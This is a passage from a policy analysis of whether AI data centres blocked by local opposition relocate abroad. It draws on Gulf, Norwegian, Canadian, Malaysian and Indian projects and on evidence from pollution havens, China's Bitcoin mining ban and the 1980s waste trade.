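Saudi Arabia has considered an additional attraction, the right to run a data centre there under another country's law. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The idea resembles an embassy, where a state keeps some of its legal protections on foreign soil. The draft describes three arrangements:

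- In a *private hub*, a foreign government would use a data centre for its own purposes, under its own law and by agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an *extended hub*, a company would operate the data centre and offer services under the foreign country's law, again with an agreement between the two governments.
- In a *virtual hub*, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi cabinet had approved. That state's courts could issue orders about the data, and the Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

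Suppose a European bank rented computing power in a Gulf virtual hub governed by French law. A French court could order the provider to hand over or protect the bank's data, much as it could if the servers were in France. The bank would benefit from cheap Gulf electricity and still be under a legal system it knows.

The draft concerns authority over data and services. It would give people living near a hub no new power to refuse it, and Saudi Arabia would still control whether the hub could exist. It might, however, weaken the argument that companies can escape regulation by moving abroad. An American company that trained models in an extended hub under American law would still be subject to American rules, provided those rules covered training.

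The consultation closed in May 2025, but the government had not enacted the law by the end of the year. A company could not rely on these protections while they were only a draft. It would also have to consider how a Saudi government would treat them during a serious dispute with the foreign state concerned.

### What the 2026 war changed

In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video with a map of its supposed location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. In October a former Iranian commander warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

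According to Reuters' sources, the UAE is now revising the plan for the wider campus. It will probably build a network of smaller sites across the country instead of a single 5-gigawatt one. Officials have also considered air defences, underground buildings and duplicate power and cooling. The first phase should still go ahead on its present site, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*.

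The evidence for a new plan is good but incomplete. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, points out that nobody has established whether the authorities have approved the revision or how it would affect costs and deadlines. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the company continually reviews the details. An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that construction had never stopped.

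Dispersal would make the project more expensive, since each site would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. It would also make it harder to pretrain one model across the whole campus, though the sites could still train separate models or use the low-communication methods described earlier. Dispersal would matter much less for serving Emirati users.

Insurance may cost more than any of this. At the Carnegie study's wartime rate of 1% a year, insuring the $30 billion first phase would cost $300 million a year, about half the electricity bill of a 1-gigawatt cluster in Epoch AI's model. Even if Gulf electricity cost half the American price, the premium would cancel nearly all of the saving. The 1% is an assumption rather than a quoted premium, and a company that expects peace might accept the risk.

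War risk therefore raises M, the extra cost of the new site in the relocation condition, so a state with no part in the siting decision can raise M. The UAE still wants the campus and American companies are still working on it, but the attacks make the Gulf a less reliable place for a company to put all its training capacity.

### Consent without a vote

In the UAE, the government that could refuse the campus is also its main sponsor. Residents have no elected local council that could reject a rezoning, and most are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job or a relative. They can't organise a referendum as people did in Coweta County. The UAE's agreement still counts as site-based consent, but it is weak evidence that the neighbours agree.

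In February 2025 the Saudi company DataVolt announced a 1.5-gigawatt AI data centre for the industrial zone of Neom, a planned development on the Red Sea. The Saudi government had evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from land in the northwest to make way for Neom. In April 2020 security forces killed Abdulrahim al-Huwaiti, who had posted videos refusing to leave. The authorities said he had fired first, which other members of the tribe disputed. Courts later sentenced three men from the tribe to death on terrorism charges, and United Nations experts connected the cases to the men's resistance to eviction. These events show how the state has treated people who refused to make room for Neom, although the evictions were not for the data centre itself.

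If one of the 41 feasible hosts in the earlier example is a government that strongly wants a cluster and needs no one else's approval, its chance of agreeing is close to 100%. The builder's chance of placing at least one cluster is then also close to 100%, even if the other 40 hosts refuse. Their decisions would still matter to a second or third builder once the willing host ran out of electricity.

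Democracies do not differ sharply from other countries in whether residents can refuse a project, as Starbase and Southaven show. Malaysia holds competitive elections, yet Johor's residents had to negotiate about dust after construction had started. Residents need a chance to refuse before the builder has permission, and enough independence from the project to use that chance.

### Narvik and Wonder Valley

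Remote places have fewer neighbours to object, and some, such as the area around Narvik in Arctic Norway, have more power than they can use. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with the British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Nscale and Aker planned 230 megawatts at Kvandal, outside Narvik, with a possible extension of 290 megawatts. The region has plenty of hydropower, little local demand and limited lines to carry the surplus south, so its electricity is among the cheapest in Europe. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a five-year agreement worth $6.2 billion for computing at Narvik. The site appealed to these companies even without a refusal elsewhere.

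Northern Norway is also reindeer-herding country for the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the region. In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licences for two wind farms further south, at Fosen, violated Sámi herders' right to their culture. The turbines had already been built, and they kept operating. The herders reached settlements only in 2023 and 2024, after large protests in Oslo. The settlements gave them compensation and let the wind farms stay. Their legal right gave the herders a lot of bargaining power, but the ruling came too late to prevent construction. Opponents of a data centre could invoke the same right if the site or its power lines interfered with herding, and they would be in a much stronger position if they did so before the chips arrived.

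In December 2024 the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary proposed Wonder Valley, a data-centre park of up to 7.5 gigawatts in the Municipal District of Greenview, a thinly populated part of northwestern Alberta. The site would burn local natural gas in its own power stations, and the full plan would cost about 70 billion Canadian dollars. O'Leary had not named a customer at that point. At full size, the park would have nearly half as much power as all 99 sites on Epoch AI's latest list combined, so it is better treated as a proposal than as capacity available to clusters displaced from Texas.

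The area lies in the territory of Treaty 8, which the Crown signed with First Nations in 1899. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier opposing the project. He objected that the province had promoted it without consulting his people, and worried about how much water it would take from the Smoky River. Under Canadian law the Crown must consult First Nations before making decisions that could affect their treaty rights, and must sometimes accommodate their concerns. The courts have held that this duty is not a veto. But a First Nation can still delay a project for years by showing that the Crown consulted badly, and builders of AI clusters want to avoid delay most of all.

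Builders can still face local refusal at remote sites. They may meet fewer objectors there than in suburban Virginia, but some of those objectors hold constitutional or treaty rights that suburban homeowners don't have.

### Foreign announcements after the November vote

After the American midterm elections, several commentators predicted that AI companies would take their clusters abroad. Sunnucks, in *Data center diaspora*, cites the $15 billion investment in Malaysia that Google's parent company announced the day after the Democrats' victories. Google did make the announcement in Kuala Lumpur on 4 November, one day after the vote. But Kuala Lumpur is 13 hours ahead of New York, so during office hours there on 4 November it was still election night or very early morning in the United States. An investment of that size would have been planned before the results were known.

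Google had been preparing for more than two years. It first announced $2 billion for a Malaysian data centre and cloud region in May 2024, in Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024). A year later the Malaysian construction company Gamuda told the stock exchange that it had agreed to sell Pearl Computing 389 acres at Port Dickson, in Negeri Sembilan state. Free Malaysia Today's *Google unit awards data centre contract to Gamuda* (2025) identifies Pearl as Google's Malaysian affiliate. The site may eventually have between 500 megawatts and 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to ServerNews' *Google вложит $15 млрд в развитие ЦОД в Малайзии*.

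Construction contracts followed in 2026, before the election. In April Gamuda won a 1.72 billion ringgit contract to build a data centre in Port Dickson for an American technology company it did not name, according to Malay Mail's *Gamuda unit bags RM1.72b contract to build hyperscale data centre* (2026). A second contract of about the same value came in August, according to The Business Times' *Gamuda seen as key winner in Malaysia’s AI data centre boom*. The second contract was for Springhill Industrial Park, where Google plans its campus, so Google is very probably the customer.

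On 2 November, the day before the vote, Google said it would spend $160 million on a reservoir and a water treatment plant for Port Dickson. The Rakyat Post's *Google Pledges To Pay for All Its Power And Water In Malaysia* (2026) puts the plant's output at 65 million litres a day. The project was already planned in May 2025, when The Star's *Gamuda inks deals worth RM1.46bil for land disposal, date centre works* (2025) described a plant of the same capacity, due in 2027, with a reservoir to follow at the end of 2028.

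Google's stated reasons are about Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028* quotes Ruth Porat, Google's president, on the country's development priorities, and Google expects the new capacity to support its local cloud region. These reasons don't settle the question, because companies seldom say in front of a country's prime minister that they would have preferred to build elsewhere. The land, the water works and at least some of the building contracts came before the vote, so the vote can't have caused them. But Google could have enlarged the plan because it saw American opposition growing well before November.

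Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $44 billion, including chips. At that rate, Google's $15 billion would pay for about 340 megawatts, a little more than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity, even if none of the money went to water, clean energy or training courses.

The Indian projects are older too. *India's data centre moment as US voter backlash opens new opportunities* (Das and Shinde, 2026) presents the election as an opening for India and mentions Google's plan for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, also worth $15 billion. Google announced that plan in October 2025. Microsoft promised India $17.5 billion in December 2025, and the next day Amazon promised $35 billion for all its businesses there by 2030. Growing demand in India and rules on keeping certain data in the country explain much of this interest. An Indian data-centre executive told Das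 and Shinde that the opportunity comes from the country's own market.

JLL expects Indian data center capacity to rise from 1.6 gigawatts in June 2026 to 6 gigawatts in 2029. The additional 4.4 gigawatts would have to serve Indian customers as well as any projects displaced from the United States. It would be enough to absorb the 3 gigawatts that a new Texas pause might delay, if builders chose to move those projects rather than wait. It equals only about 2 percent of the 191 gigawatts that Orennia considers at political risk, though most of that capacity may never have had a customer.

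Das and Shinde also write that public discontent over data centres is rare in India, but Google's Visakhapatnam project has led to protests over water, according to iXBT. In Finland, where Google is planning a multibillion-euro expansion, a regulator ordered the company in October to stop work at two sites until it had completed environmental impact assessments, Fakti.bg reports. A company that leaves the United States to avoid objections may face similar ones abroad and have less experience of dealing with them there.

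Some evidence suggests that AI companies are interested in moving abroad. Sunnucks reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing describes a search for data centres worldwide to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Those risks could include hostile state laws, but also grid failures, storms or dependence on a few suppliers. Stanislav Kazanov of the software firm Innowise told Sunnucks that some computing would leave and that the election had only accelerated a trend. He expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power first, and thinks training is more likely to go abroad than the computing that answers American users. Arnold Platz, who runs a technology recycling firm in Hungary, called the movement "diversification, not an exodus". Both men work in Europe's technology industry, but neither chooses sites for an AI company,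 so their views are informed guesses.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, is more doubtful that many countries could take the work. He told Das and Shinde's newspaper in November that many can offer land, permits and connectivity, but that finding power is harder, followed by ensuring the site is safe. He thinks high energy costs rule out most of Europe, poor infrastructure and connectivity rule out most of Latin America, and the difficulty of building power stations probably rules out most of Africa. The Gulf meets his requirement for power but now does badly on safety. If he is right, the number of feasible foreign hosts, N in the earlier formula, is small, and builders who want hundreds of megawatts quickly will compete for the same few. Those countries can host an American company's cluster only if Washington also allows the chips to be exported.

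## How far factories and Bitcoin mines moved

Nobody has measured what share of refused data-centre capacity reappears elsewhere, but economists have studied for decades whether the dirtiest factories leave when a government tightens its pollution rules. Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because a Bitcoin mine is also a building full of computers, and China ordered its mines to close in 2021.

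### The pollution haven hypothesis

A pollution haven is a place that attracts polluting activity because its environmental rules are weaker. The idea became a political issue in the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating the free-trade agreement NAFTA. Critics predicted that polluting factories would move to Mexico, harming the environment there and destroying jobs further north.

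In *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, Taylor (2004) separates two claims that researchers had sometimes confused. The weaker claim, which he calls the pollution haven effect, is that stricter rules at home affect location at the margin, reducing exports of dirty goods or increasing imports of them. The stronger claim, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that rules decide where dirty industries locate, so when trade barriers fall, these industries move from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones.

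Suppose strict rules add $20 to the cost of making a tonne of steel, while a typical steelmaker would pay an extra $50 a tonne to produce in a laxer country and ship the steel back. Most steelmakers will stay, but a few near ports, whose extra cost would be under $20, will leave. In this case the weak claim is true but the strong one is false. As Taylor puts it, the effect is necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis.

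The strong form also requires that richer countries choose stricter rules, that those rules substantially raise the cost of dirty goods, and that no other cost difference, such as wages or access to raw materials, outweighs that increase. Even then, the move need not be harmful. In Taylor and Brian Copeland's 1994 model, pollution stays local, each government weighs it against income, and trade leaves people better off even though dirty production moves. That result resembles Revesz's defence of competition between states and has the same weakness when the harm crosses borders.

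### American counties under the Clean Air Act

The most detailed evidence on factories comes from the American Clean Air Act. After Congress amended the law in 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency set national limits for four air pollutants and classified every county each year by whether its air met them. If a county exceeds a limit, it is a "nonattainment" county, and a company making a large investment in a plant there that emits the pollutant must install state-of-the-art controls. Since 1977 the company has also had to offset any new emissions with cuts from another source in the county. In other counties the required equipment is cheaper and companies need no offsets. Economists can therefore compare similar factories under strict and lax versions of the same law.

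In *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) found that nonattainment status, which US counties receive when they fail to meet a federal air quality standard, reduced plant openings in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. In an earlier version, which used plant data from 1963 to 1992, they describe the result as a shift of polluting activity to cleaner, less populated areas.

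Regulators were stricter with larger plants, so industries with large plants responded most, and production shifted towards smaller firms with a single plant. Existing large plants were exempt from some of the new requirements, so their owners had a reason to keep old, dirty equipment running. Becker and Henderson conclude that both responses made the environment worse. The 250-ton threshold that Project Jupiter's developers tried to stay below comes from the same law.

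Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2001) covered existing plants as well as new ones, using 1.75 million observations from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. He compared polluting plants with clean plants in the same county, and followed individual plants as their county's nonattainment status changed, to remove the effects of recessions, oil shocks and the general movement of industry to the South. Between 1972 and 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs (3.4% of American manufacturing employment), $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to other counties. The jobs figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 118,000 to 1.07 million.

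It would be easy to read this as 590,000 jobs that moved, or that the country lost, but it is neither. Suppose a strict county and a lax county each have 100 jobs, and 10 jobs move from the first to the second. The strict county now has 90 and the lax one 110. The gap between them is 20, although only 10 jobs moved and the country lost none. If strict counties lose J jobs and a share L of those jobs reappears in lax counties, then

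measured gap = J × (1 + L), and national loss = J × (1 − L).

The gap of 590,000 jobs is compatible with every leakage rate from zero to 100%. At zero, the country lost 590,000 jobs and none moved, while at 100%, 295,000 jobs moved and the country lost none. Greenstone warns that the comparison could overstate losses in nonattainment counties by up to a factor of two. He doubts that all the activity moved to other counties, because counties often changed status and because steel and paper mills are expensive to replace. A comparison of data-centre construction in counties with and without moratoria would have the same problem.

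Greenstone also checked whether companies were waiting for the strict rules to lapse. When he excluded counties that were about to regain attainment status, his estimates barely changed. Data-centre builders may behave differently under a pause with a known end date, since a factory owner in the 1970s could not be sure when the county's air would improve.

The Clean Air Act made production more expensive without forbidding it, so these results are more relevant to the conditions a county sets than to a ban. The 26% to 45% fall in new plants suggests that conditions alone can redirect a good deal of construction when similar land is available nearby under easier rules.

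### Investment and trade abroad

Some regulated companies expanded outside the United States. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and measured the share of each company's domestic plants in each industry that came under the strict county rules. When that share rose, companies increased their foreign assets by 5.3%. The 2006 working paper also reports a 9% increase in foreign output.

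The movement was smaller than these percentages suggest. In that paper, Hanna calculates that the extra foreign investment came to about 0.6% of the companies' domestic assets in polluting industries. Her method doesn't count companies that responded by moving to another American county, so she treats the estimate as a lower bound on the effect of a uniform national rule, which would have left only foreign alternatives. A statewide or national limit on data centres could similarly lead fewer projects to move to the next county and more to move further away.

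When the heavily regulated companies expanded, they did not favour developing countries. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, in which companies look for the weakest rules. The companies seem to have chosen places that suited them for other reasons.

Studies of trade had often found that regulation had no effect, or even that industries with high pollution costs exported more. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) explains how researchers could get such results even if regulation was pushing production abroad. They usually measured strictness by an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it added, and that share changes when companies leave.

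A hypothetical sector has two equally large industries, one spending 5% on pollution control and the other 1%, for an average of 3%. New rules raise these costs to 8% and 2%. The dirtier industry then closes and its customers buy from abroad. The sector's average spending falls to 2%, so its regulation appears to have loosened while imports rose. Judging how demanding counties are by the terms data-centre builders accepted is misleading in the same way, because the builders that refused the harshest terms aren't in the sample.

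Conditions abroad that researchers can't observe cause two further errors. If another country has a cost advantage in some sector, the dirtiest American plants in that sector may have closed long ago, leaving high imports and low spending on pollution control. If the other country tightens its pollution rules, dirty production shifts towards the United States, so American spending on pollution control rises while imports fall. In all these cases, the data can make regulation look harmless, or even helpful, to domestic industry.

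Levinson and Taylor controlled for the fixed differences between sectors by studying changes from 1977 to 1986. They predicted each sector's pollution costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as residents' incomes and the pollution from other industries. Those conditions influence how strictly a state regulates pollution, but one small sector hardly affects them. With this correction, a 1% rise in pollution costs was associated with a 0.4% rise in net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and a 0.6% rise from Canada. Without it, the figures were 0.2% and 0.4%. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the total growth in trade over the period.

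The weak form thus has good support, but there is much less evidence for the strong form. The United States has been strict about local air pollution and lax about greenhouse gases, so if the strong form were true, smog-producing industries should leave the country and carbon-intensive ones should move in. *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a study of American manufacturing, found no evidence that greenhouse-gas emissions had moved to or from the country since 1990.

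### Why the dirtiest industries stayed

Economists often say these effects are modest because pollution control is a small part of a factory's costs. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) tested this explanation against two others. One was that most American trade is with rich countries that have similar rules. The other was that polluting industries are less "footloose" than most, meaning that they cost more to move.

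The study covered 382 manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. It compared each industry's net imports, as a share of American shipments, with its spending on pollution control, as a share of materials costs, in each year. It also accounted for tariffs, the use of skilled labour and capital, and fixed differences between industries. On average, pollution control cost about 1% as much as materials. Across all industries, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A 10% rise in pollution costs went with a 0.4% rise in net imports, an elasticity of 0.04.

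Splitting the trade data by partner still showed no significant effect for the rich countries of the OECD, but gave an elasticity of about 0.2 for all other countries, five times the overall figure. This conflicts somewhat with the other studies, since Hanna's multinationals did not favour developing countries and Levinson and Taylor found a larger response in trade with Canada than with Mexico. Hanna's result may be compatible, because American imports can come from foreign-owned factories, which would not appear in data on American companies' investments. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile, although the two studies cover different years and use different methods.

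Ederington and colleagues then measured how difficult each industry was to move, in three ways:

- the cost of transporting its product, after allowing for distance,
- the value of its buildings and other structures relative to annual sales, and
- how closely its plants cluster together, which suggests that companies gain from being near one another.

Cement had high transport and plant costs. Books and motorcycles had some of the lowest plant costs, while aircraft, jewellery and office computers were among the cheapest goods to ship relative to their value. The table gives the estimated response to a one-percentage-point rise in pollution costs, which would nearly double those costs for the average industry.

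| Type of industry | Rise in net imports | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to move on all three measures | 0.2 percentage points | 0.04 |
| Median on all three | 0.96 percentage points | About 0.2 |
| Easy to move on all three | 1.5 percentage points | 0.32 |

(The article's text describes these changes as decreases, but its coefficients are positive and its conclusions are about rising imports.) The most mobile industries responded eight times as strongly as the least mobile. Plant costs explained most of the difference and were the only one of the three measures that remained statistically significant when the study included them all. Clustering had no clear effect, perhaps because companies sometimes cluster around a local resource and could find the same resource abroad.

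Industries with the highest pollution costs responded less than other industries, though this result was only marginally significant. They should have responded most if pollution control cost too little to matter. Most of the difference disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for immobility, because the heavy polluters, such as makers of chemicals and primary metals, tended to be the industries least able to leave. An average over all factories is therefore a poor guide to how a business that is both heavily regulated and easy to move would respond.

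The study measured trade and did not follow individual plants. Net imports rise when an American factory closes, but also when the factory stays open and loses customers to a foreign competitor. The data also end in 1992, before China became the world's largest exporter of manufactured goods. Slides from the International Economic Association (2024), citing work by Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor, list as a stylised fact that dirty industries are more exposed to trade than clean ones. This can be consistent with the footloose finding, because a product can cross borders easily even if the plant that makes it can't. Copper smelters, for example, stay where they are for decades, while buyers ship their copper worldwide.

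### Used batteries in Mexico

Trade studies usually cannot identify who lives near the replacement factories. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that several of these studies agree that stricter American policy increases net imports, but that they do not examine where foreign production or pollution rose. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) examined this for one industry, the recycling of lead-acid car batteries.

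Recyclers break up used batteries and melt down the lead, which can escape into the air. In 2009 a new American standard cut the permitted concentration of airborne lead to a tenth of the old limit. Tanaka and colleagues found that lead in the air then fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries, and exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. They also found that Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to comparable industries.

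To measure the effect on newborns, the researchers compared births within two miles of the Mexican plants with births slightly further away. The two groups of families lived in much the same area but differed in their exposure to lead. Birth outcomes worsened close to the plants relative to those further out. *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports more babies with low birthweight.

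The Americans could send the work across the border without moving a factory, because Mexico already had recycling plants and the batteries could reach them by lorry. An AI company that is refused permission can do much the same by renting chips in another country. Tanaka and colleagues stress that researchers had found little earlier evidence of this kind of displacement from rich to poor countries. Batteries may be an unusually clear case because the border was near, the standard changed a lot and the plants already existed, so they are a poor guide to how often displacement happens. They are much better evidence of how badly it can affect people who had no part in the decision.

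### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Roughly every ten minutes, one machine finds an answer and its owner receives newly issued bitcoins. The network's total computing power, called the hash rate, is the number of guesses all the machines make each second. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep to the ten-minute pace.

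China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin hash rate in September 2019 and 46% by April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps mining using data from mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards). On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on mining, and over the following weeks provincial authorities shut mines across Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan. The global hash rate fell from about 180 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second in mid-May to about 90 in early July, but was back near 180 by December.

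Some machines left quickly. BIT Mining, a Chinese company, had its first 320 machines in Kazakhstan a month after the announcement. CNBC reported in June that a Guangzhou logistics firm was flying three tonnes of mining machines to Maryland. A typical machine of the time weighed about 15 kilograms, cooled itself with fans, and needed only a power socket and a basic internet connection. Finding foreign sites with electricity was harder than moving the machines, and many spent months in warehouses while their owners looked.

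China had 46% of the total before it disappeared from the Cambridge map, so every other country's share would have risen even if no machine had moved. Higher shares alone therefore don't show a huge migration to the United States and Kazakhstan, though the map is often cited as evidence of one. The middle column below shows what each share would have been if every Chinese machine had been switched off and nothing else had changed.

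| Country | April 2021 | If China's machines had only switched off | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 13% | 11% | 5% |

Most of the apparent American and Kazakh gains in Bitcoin mining by August therefore came from a fall in the world total, which raised each country's share. Mining abroad grew mainly in the autumn, as the total recovered.

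China's reported share of Bitcoin mining rose from zero in August to 22% in September, but miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge suggests that many operators had kept mining covertly, using foreign internet addresses to hide their location, and stopped hiding it once the immediate danger seemed to have passed. If so, some machines that Cambridge counted abroad in the summer had never left China. The pools that supplied the data also covered less than half of the network. Covert mining in China has continued. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China was again the third-largest mining country, with about 14% of the total according to the industry tracker Hashrate Index.

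The ban seems to have delayed the Bitcoin network's growth by several months but done little to limit its eventual size. The hash rate regained its old level in about seven months, so a crude estimate would put leakage close to 100%. But without the ban, the hash rate would probably have been higher by December, because it was already growing and the price of bitcoin more than doubled between July and November 2021, which would have attracted new machines. Some of the recovery also happened inside China, so it was not leakage.

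Bitcoin's rules made replacing closed mines unusually attractive. The network issued about 900 bitcoins a day in 2021 regardless of how many machines were running. When half of them stopped, each remaining machine earned twice as many bitcoins once the software had made mining easier. A miner in Texas therefore profited directly from every closure in Sichuan. If vetoes made computing scarce, AI companies' customers would also pay more for it, but some would buy less, and no rule keeps total spending constant.

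The move also changed how the miners' electricity was generated. De Vries, Gallersdörfer, Klaaßen and Stoll (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint*, combined the Cambridge map with data on how each region generates power. They estimated that renewable sources supplied 42% of Bitcoin's electricity on average in 2020 but only 25% in August 2021, after miners lost access to Chinese hydropower and turned to Kazakh coal and American gas. Emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 17%, so the network would have had to use 14% less electricity to keep its emissions level.

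That estimate has the same weaknesses as the map. August 2021 was one of the two months in which China appeared to have no miners, and if any were secretly running on power from Sichuan's dams, the true mix was cleaner than estimated. The direction of the change is still plausible. A refusal can increase total harm if the work moves to a dirtier grid, even when the leakage rate is below 100%.

### Kazakhstan and New York

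Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang and had cheap coal power, but not enough for all the miners who arrived. Electricity demand rose by about 8% in 2021, several times its usual growth, and the country had shortages that autumn. The government introduced a surcharge on miners' electricity in January 2022, and later that month the grid operator cut them off. A 2023 law required miners to obtain licences and limited when they could buy power from the national grid. Kazakhstan's share of Bitcoin mining on the Cambridge map had already fallen from 18% in August 2021 to 13% in January 2022.

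Miners were refused a second time within a year. They had chosen a host that was willing but had little spare capacity, and they used up the capacity that had attracted them. Builders considering Johor or Thailand could face the same problem, although a government that reviews each gigawatt-scale project in advance is less likely to be surprised than one dealing with thousands of small, sometimes illegal, mines.

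New York acted more narrowly. In November 2022, Governor Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply Bitcoin mines directly. New mines could still open if they bought electricity from the grid, so new miners had little need to leave the state. The law also exempted applications already filed, including one from Greenidge, whose gas-powered mine on Seneca Lake had inspired much of the campaign for it. Nobody seems to have isolated how much mining the moratorium moved, and the general shift towards Texas, with its cheap power, would make that difficult.

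### Where training clusters fall on the scale

AI training is about as footloose as an industry can be on Ederington and colleagues' first measure, because its product is a file that costs almost nothing to send anywhere. The result is less clear on their most important measure, plant costs.

In their results for plant costs alone, the estimated effect of regulation shrinks as structures become more valuable relative to sales, and reaches zero when structures are worth about 39% of a year's sales. The average industry's ratio was 24%. The Carnegie study's model implies annual revenue of roughly $24 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except the computing hardware at $14 billion. If all of that counts as structures, the ratio is 58%, well above the level at which the estimated effect reaches zero. The ratio is probably 10% to 25%, which is average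 or below, if only the buildings and land count. Coefficients from 1980s factories can't be applied to AI clusters with any precision, but the calculation suggests that whether regulation would move a cluster depends on how much of the power and cooling equipment the company could take with it.

Before construction, none of the second site's rivals has sunk costs, so even the higher ratio matters less. A cluster at the planning stage is probably more mobile than a paper mill and much less mobile than a Bitcoin mine. Several differences separate it from the mine:

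| | Bitcoin mine in 2021 | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical unit | 15-kilogram machine, about 3 kilowatts, fans | Rack of 72 chips weighing over a tonne, about 120 kilowatts, liquid cooling |
| Hardware cost per kilowatt | At most a few thousand dollars | About $30,000 |
| Links between machines | Hardly any | Very fast and continuous for pretraining |
| Interrupted power | Loses only the income from that time | Leaves costly chips idle and can halt a run |

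A Bitcoin miner could put a few hundred machines in a shed beside a small power station and a few hundred more in another country. Chinese miners kept operating in secret because their machines were small and scattered. The large single sites that AI companies want for pretraining are much rarer than sheds, and their owners can't hide them, because analysts can estimate the power of an AI campus from satellite images of its cooling equipment. A host that refuses a large cluster can therefore be fairly sure that the builder has obeyed, whereas China could not be sure that miners had.

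Electricity is a miner's largest running cost, so miners move towards cheap power and accept frequent interruptions in exchange for it. In August 2023, the mining company Riot earned about $32 million in credits for using less electricity in Texas, far more than the bitcoin it mined that month was worth. An AI company pays roughly ten times as much as a miner for hardware per kilowatt and loses much more money when its machines stop. Its power contracts often run for a decade or longer, so leaving one early is expensive. But these costs also give the company a strong reason to pay for a replacement site quickly, whereas a miner with old machines may sell them instead.

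The relocation of Bitcoin mining has made some of those replacement sites easier to find. Mining companies that built in the United States now control land with working grid connections, which AI companies value more than miners do. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to provide about 200 megawatts of capacity for the AI cloud firm CoreWeave under 12-year contracts. Converting a mine requires new cooling, networks and often a new building, but it avoids much of the wait for power. A cluster that one county refuses may be built at a Bitcoin mine in another, where residents already live with the mine's noise.

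Export law also makes AI clusters harder to move than Bitcoin mines. A miner leaving Sichuan in 2021 could generally ship its machines to any country where it could rent space, but the owner of advanced AI chips needs an American export licence for many destinations.

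## How waste traders and shipowners avoided controls, and what regulators did

A factory or a Bitcoin mine needs a new host only when it moves. Waste traders in the 1980s needed a new host for almost every shipload, and shipowners could change which country's law governed a ship without moving it. Regulators spent decades trying to keep up with both groups, and some of their rules were much harder to avoid than others.

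### Philadelphia's waste

In 1976 Congress passed a law that made American companies track hazardous waste from the factory to its final disposal. In *The Toxic Ship*, a history of the waste trade, Müller (2023) reports that the number of American landfills then fell by almost half. The cost of burying a ton of toxic waste rose from $2.50 in 1978 to $200 in 1987. In the short term, the law sharply increased the illegal dumping that Congress had wanted to stop.

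Philadelphia had closed its own landfills by the end of the 1970s, and the federal government made it stop dumping sewage sludge in the Atlantic at the end of 1980. New sites were hard to find. A waste hauler called Ace wanted to store small firms' hazardous waste in an industrial part of South Philadelphia, less than half a mile from some homes. Neighbours campaigned against the plan for almost two years and won the city's support. Ace's lawyer said the firms had been pouring their waste down toilets or leaving it in drums behind their buildings. If he was right, blocking the site didn't reduce the waste and may have left it in worse places.

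For years Philadelphia had relied on landfills across the river in New Jersey. New Jersey banned waste from other states in 1973, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down by seven votes to two because it restricted trade between states. But Philadelphia's main landfill in New Jersey closed in November 1985, and by then private contractors were offering to take the city's waste abroad.

### The voyage of the Khian Sea

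In the late summer of 1986 a freighter called the Khian Sea left Philadelphia for the Bahamas with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's incinerators. The city had hired a local waste hauler, which hired a shipping company registered in the Bahamas, which chartered the ship from another Bahamian company. A firm in Annapolis, Maryland, told the captain where to go, and the ship sailed under the Liberian flag. With so many parties involved, it was hard to hold any one of them responsible for the ash.

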